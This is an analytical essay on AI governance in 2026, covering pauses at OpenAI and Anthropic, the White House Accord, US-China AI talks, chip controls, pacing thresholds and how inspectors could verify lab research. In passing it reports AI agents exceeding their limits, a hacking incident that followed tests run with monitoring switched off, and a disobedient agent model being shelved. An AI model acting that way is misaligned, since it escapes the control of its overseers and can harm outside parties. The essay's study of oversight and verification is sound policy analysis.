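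The 14-day rule therefore barely slows the feedback loop, though it gives people two weeks to study a model before it helps build the next one. It also commits Anthropic to a much weaker version of a practice that the company wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and a first small step.

### Fear, strategy or repair

The table compares the evidence for each motive. It also has a column for ordinary repair, which a company would do after an accident whatever its motives.

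| Episode | Hope of gain | Fear of rivals | Fear of the technology | Ordinary repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge (February) | Fewer limits on new products | Won't pause without a significant lead | None clear | None |
| OpenAI's first pause (July–August) | Existing products stayed on sale | None clear | Wider monitoring at a cost of about 20% | Followed a break-in and led to security fixes |
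| Anthropic's partial pause (August) | None clear | None clear | Stopped riskier training for several weeks | Followed breaches at three organizations |
| Astra released (September) | Faster revenue growth | A rival had released a model two days earlier | Full hacking abilities restricted | None |
| Amodei's essay (September) | A common limit could protect a leader | Pacing must not exceed the lead over China | Asks for slower progress | Responds partly to another company's accident |
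| OpenAI's second pause (September) | None clear | None clear | Training now stays offline | Lasted 11 days, until OpenAI had fixed the flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (September) | Customers may not want a disobedient agent | None clear | Gave up a planned release | The model had a known fault |
| OpenAI postpones its listing (September) | Still sought $30 billion | Hurried to sign investors before Anthropic's listing | Cited safety work | None |
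| Anthropic's delay (November) | Kept selling existing models | Unreleased models are harder to copy | At least six weeks, plus the 14-day wait | None, according to Amodei |

Much of what OpenAI did looks like ordinary repair. Both of its pauses followed accidents, and it restarted training once it had fixed the flaws it knew about, much as the 737 MAX returned to service after Boeing corrected its software. Unlike Boeing, OpenAI fixed the barriers around its models faster than it could fix the behaviour that made them necessary. Its decision to keep training offline suggests that it knew this.

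Repair doesn't explain Anthropic's November delay. Critics of the company could instead see calls for restraint as a strategic retreat, in which a company slows down, or asks everyone to, because it expects to benefit. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get the rules written in their favour. China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people saw the essay as marketing before the listing.

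The charge is plausible because a shared limit on pace would let a company that is already ahead keep its lead while spending less to defend it. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage. The listing also gave Anthropic a reason to look responsible. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may also be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

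But a company that delays its training alone lets competitors catch up. Anthropic did so in November without any assurance from Google or OpenAI, which is what Sacks had asked for. The timing also makes marketing a less likely explanation for the delay, because Amodei announced it after the shares had been sold. He may have waited because an earlier announcement could have lowered the price. Martin notes that shares in AI companies had fallen in the week after Amodei's first essay.

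The most likely explanation is that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic do fear the technology, but have so far acted on that fear only when they could tolerate the losses. The companies gave up weeks of training, some computing power and one finished model. Neither accepted a delay long enough to provide the extra year or two Amodei wants.

There is also little evidence from 2026 about whether restraint by one company leads others to follow. Google had released its four models before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, so the releases can't have been a response to it. Altman copied the promise about evaluators within hours, but a lab gives up much less by opening itself to inspection than by slowing down. Nobody had publicly matched the six-week delay by early December. Anthropic will face a harder choice in January if its security work is unfinished and Google has pulled ahead, because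 extending the delay would then hurt it more than the first six weeks did.

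## What governments did in 2026

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had limited how fast its own labs could automate AI research. American leaders argued that a slowdown would help China, and Chinese advisers and state media suspected it would help the United States. The two governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold talks on the risks. The toughest limits either government placed on AI development were American chip controls, which slow only China.

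### The American case against a pause

In September, as executives called for slower development, President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said any slowdown would benefit only China, according to the Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also cited China when he said the United States couldn't pause.

Bessent's argument would no longer hold if China paused in a way Americans could verify. But if the danger is a hoax, as Trump argues, the United States has no reason to slow down even if China stops.

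Trump sounded slightly more cautious by November. At a summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He still opposed rules that would "control or stifle" it.

Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, and that American labs must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right about chips, the United States could probably pause for a few months without losing that lead. But Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are, and a government that fears the models will worry about the smaller gap. There is no public sign that either country has offered the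 other a mutual pause, so Bessent's claim that China would refuse is untested.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than the labs. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Other lawmakers proposed halting data centre construction. Congress had passed none of these measures.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

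In early 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Defense Department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term normally used for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

The dispute was about how the military could use existing models, and Anthropic hadn't asked anyone to slow down research. An official might think that elected governments should decide such questions even if he wasn't afraid of China, so the dispute is weaker evidence of fear of rivals than it first appears.

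It did show other labs what could happen if they refused the government. OpenAI's quick deal with the department also showed that the government could replace one lab with another. A lab that feared losing government work would find it harder to hold back alone.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for artificial intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

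The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Nvidia and Meta could sign it even though Jensen Huang had rejected a pause and Mark Zuckerberg wanted each lab to choose its own pace. In Gan's model, such an agreement leaves labs with as much reason to race as before.

Audits could still prevent some accidents. An auditor who checked whether safeguards were running might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the same auditor might not object to a lab doubling the speed of its research while following all its own rules.

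On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The appointment alone doesn't show whether he will use the job to watch foreign labs or to make American ones disclose more.

The federal government also has a 30-day early access programme for new models. Fist and colleagues give it as an example of how defenders can find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same abilities. This precaution against misuse costs a lab up to a month of sales. It needn't slow the automation of research, since a lab could use the new model internally during those 30 days.

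### State laws

American rules that legally bind frontier labs came mainly from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a risk that few other laws cover. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

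Neither law limits the pace of research, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. In California, the penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. At its October rate, Anthropic earned that much about every six and a half minutes.

State governments don't have to worry about military competition with China, which may make it easier for them to act on fear of AI. But they still have reason to fear that companies will move elsewhere. They also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

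### How China replied

Chinese state media treated the September calls for a slowdown as an attempt to protect American dominance. Experts who advise the government were more measured. After Amodei and Altman published new warnings on 30 November, several of these experts spoke at a forum in Hong Kong, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

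Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered most. He wanted restrictions to apply only to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, said scientific evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought recursive self-improvement had already begun.

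These advisers don't deny the danger, and their proposals could be stricter than they sound. OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits in July, so Gao's rule might cover the systems that labs use to automate research. Gong recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, as they did with the 737 MAX, and a regulator with similar powers over AI could stop a lab from using a model.

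China's existing AI rules mostly apply to products. Under measures that took effect in 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must meet security requirements and get an assessment of any service that could influence public opinion. The measures exempt research and development that doesn't involve offering a service to the Chinese public. Reuters reports that China is proposing further duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Unless the new rules cover companies' internal work, a Chinese company could automate its own research without breaking either set of rules.

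China's leaders talk about losing control of AI. On 19 November Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its principles. A government that wants AI under human control may also want political control over it. Neither Xi's statement nor the framework committed China to developing AI more slowly.

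China has a reason to reject a slowdown even if its leaders are very afraid of the technology. If China and the United States slowed by the same amount, China would stay behind. Amodei's plan combines slower development in democracies with tighter chip restrictions on China, so Chinese officials have heard the case for caution from someone who also wants to hold their country back.

### Limits on the other side's chips

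On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It later said that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese AI, as 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

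Fear of rivals explains the chip controls better than fear of the technology does. Somebody who feared the technology might also want China to have fewer chips, but would want some limit on American labs too, and the government imposed none.

The hope of gain weakened American export controls. The United States let Nvidia sell China its H200 processor under licence, and Trump suggested that it could allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He had postponed tougher limits before his trip to China, saying he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". A government that cared only about staying ahead would probably sell China none of these chips, unless it wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

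Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building up its own chip industry. If he is right, China is giving up some computing power now to depend less on the United States later. That suggests fear of rivals, although a successful chip industry would also be very profitable.

### An incident channel and a dialogue

In late September, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

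Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". The White House promised another exchange by November, and Beijing promised one in November.

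The channel could be useful if an AI attack looked like a military one, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. After the OpenAI attacks, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

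Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, described similar gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said China and the United States first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. It also wanted more countries to take part. A source close to the Chinese negotiators had told the account that time was short in September, so the specifics would have to wait for November.

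The last reporting question is the hardest, because a government may hide an incident, as the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk, and it can't report one that its companies have hidden or haven't noticed.

### What the November talks produced

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the talks but accused the United States of contradicting itself by restricting technology exports while promoting cooperation.

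After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the summit included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government explained how anyone would monitor it. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. If Bessent described the new agreement correctly, it comes close to one of the limits for which the Defense Department punished Anthropic nine months earlier.

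The Chinese and US governments confirmed that their next AI dialogue would be on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything. The Shenzhen summit produced statements about human control of AI, but no known limit on research and no published rules for the incident channel.

The two governments gave up very little to get this far. Like the 1963 hotline, an incident channel works even between countries that are racing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump was willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. That confidence seemed to make talking easier, but there is no sign that it made him willing to slow down. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

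Trade gave the United States and China another reason to keep talking. But the AI talks are part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt them even if neither side changes its view of how dangerous AI is. The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

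### Thresholds for slowing down

Fist and colleagues, at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest an agreement that would take effect only if the danger became more serious. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving more customers, developing new uses for existing models, or working on safety and on defences against AI-enabled attacks.

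Fist and Khan point out in a shorter version of the argument on Noah Smith's blog that much of the disagreement about pacing comes from different forecasts. People who expect automation to speed up research only slightly can accept a limit on extreme acceleration, because they don't expect the limit to apply. The proposal also weakens the objection to pacing that comes from greed, since a lab could keep earning money from the computing power it moved.

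Setting the threshold would be difficult. Suppose a lab had to slow down once its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was just below that, but the margin of error extended above it, so nobody could be sure whether the company had crossed the threshold. The assessment also took METR 11 weeks, during which a lab working at double speed would make 22 weeks of ordinary progress.

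A threshold based on the share of research that AI agents lead would be easier to state, but Anthropic bases its figure for that share on ratings by its own models. The company has little reason to understate the figure now, but it would have a strong reason to do so if a high figure led to restrictions.

Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain more time to manage the risks. A reader of the blog post objected that this seemed to require more of the research that pacing would restrict. Most of the group's proposals avoid that problem because they would extend the lead by limiting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, or by protecting American models from theft and copying. But those measures would also give China more reason to fear the United States, so the two parts of the plan work together only if the extra time is worth more than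 the lost trust.

### What inspectors could check

Bessent's argument that China won't pause would be weaker if the United States could verify a Chinese pause. Fist and colleagues recommend a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose operations outsiders could fully verify. They also want American intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor another country's computing power without its help.

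| Method | What it could show about research inside a lab | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | How much work agents do | Mistaken or dishonest ratings |
| Tracking chips | How much computing power a lab has, and where | What the chips are doing |
| Repeating samples of logged work | Whether the lab's records are accurate | Work on chips that keep no records |
| Tests by a standards body | What a model can do | Models that the lab never submits |
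| Evaluators inside the lab | How research is changing | Projects that staff hide from them |

Tracking could begin with sales records, but chips can be resold or smuggled. A chip's response time can also help to prove its location. If the chip answers a signal from a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way. Signals move through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

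In December, members of Congress were trying to require location tracking for exported chips, alongside tighter export controls on China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. Location tracking could also help verify a rule that applied to both countries, but China would have little reason to accept it unless American chips in American data centres were tracked too. It would also miss Chinese chips that lacked the feature.

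Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for. A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, train models and run its agents' experiments, and these tasks can look very similar. During reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors would therefore struggle to check that a lab had moved its computing power from research to sales, as Fist and colleagues propose.

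More intrusive checks could narrow the uncertainty. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional records of a model's weights, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Inspectors could also rerun parts of the recorded training on their own machines. If 1% of the recorded segments were false, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the method can't detect work on a chip that inspectors don't know about, and a lab might refuse the checks because the records could reveal its trade secrets.

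Even if a treaty froze the number of chips, better algorithms could keep doubling effective compute every eight months or so for a while, according to estimates that Lermen cites. Progress might slow, though, if the experiments themselves needed more chips. An agent could also find a better training method in a small experiment that no monitoring system would flag.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could get labs and governments to use the same tests, which would make thresholds easier to compare between countries. It could also test models before release. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

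A standard applied at release would come too late to control a model that had already helped build its successor. A standards body would therefore need access to the models that labs use only internally, and to the experiments those models run. The American nuclear industry accepted intrusive inspections by its own institute after Three Mile Island, but its companies had few commercial secrets to protect from each other, while AI labs would have to show inspectors the work that gives them their lead.
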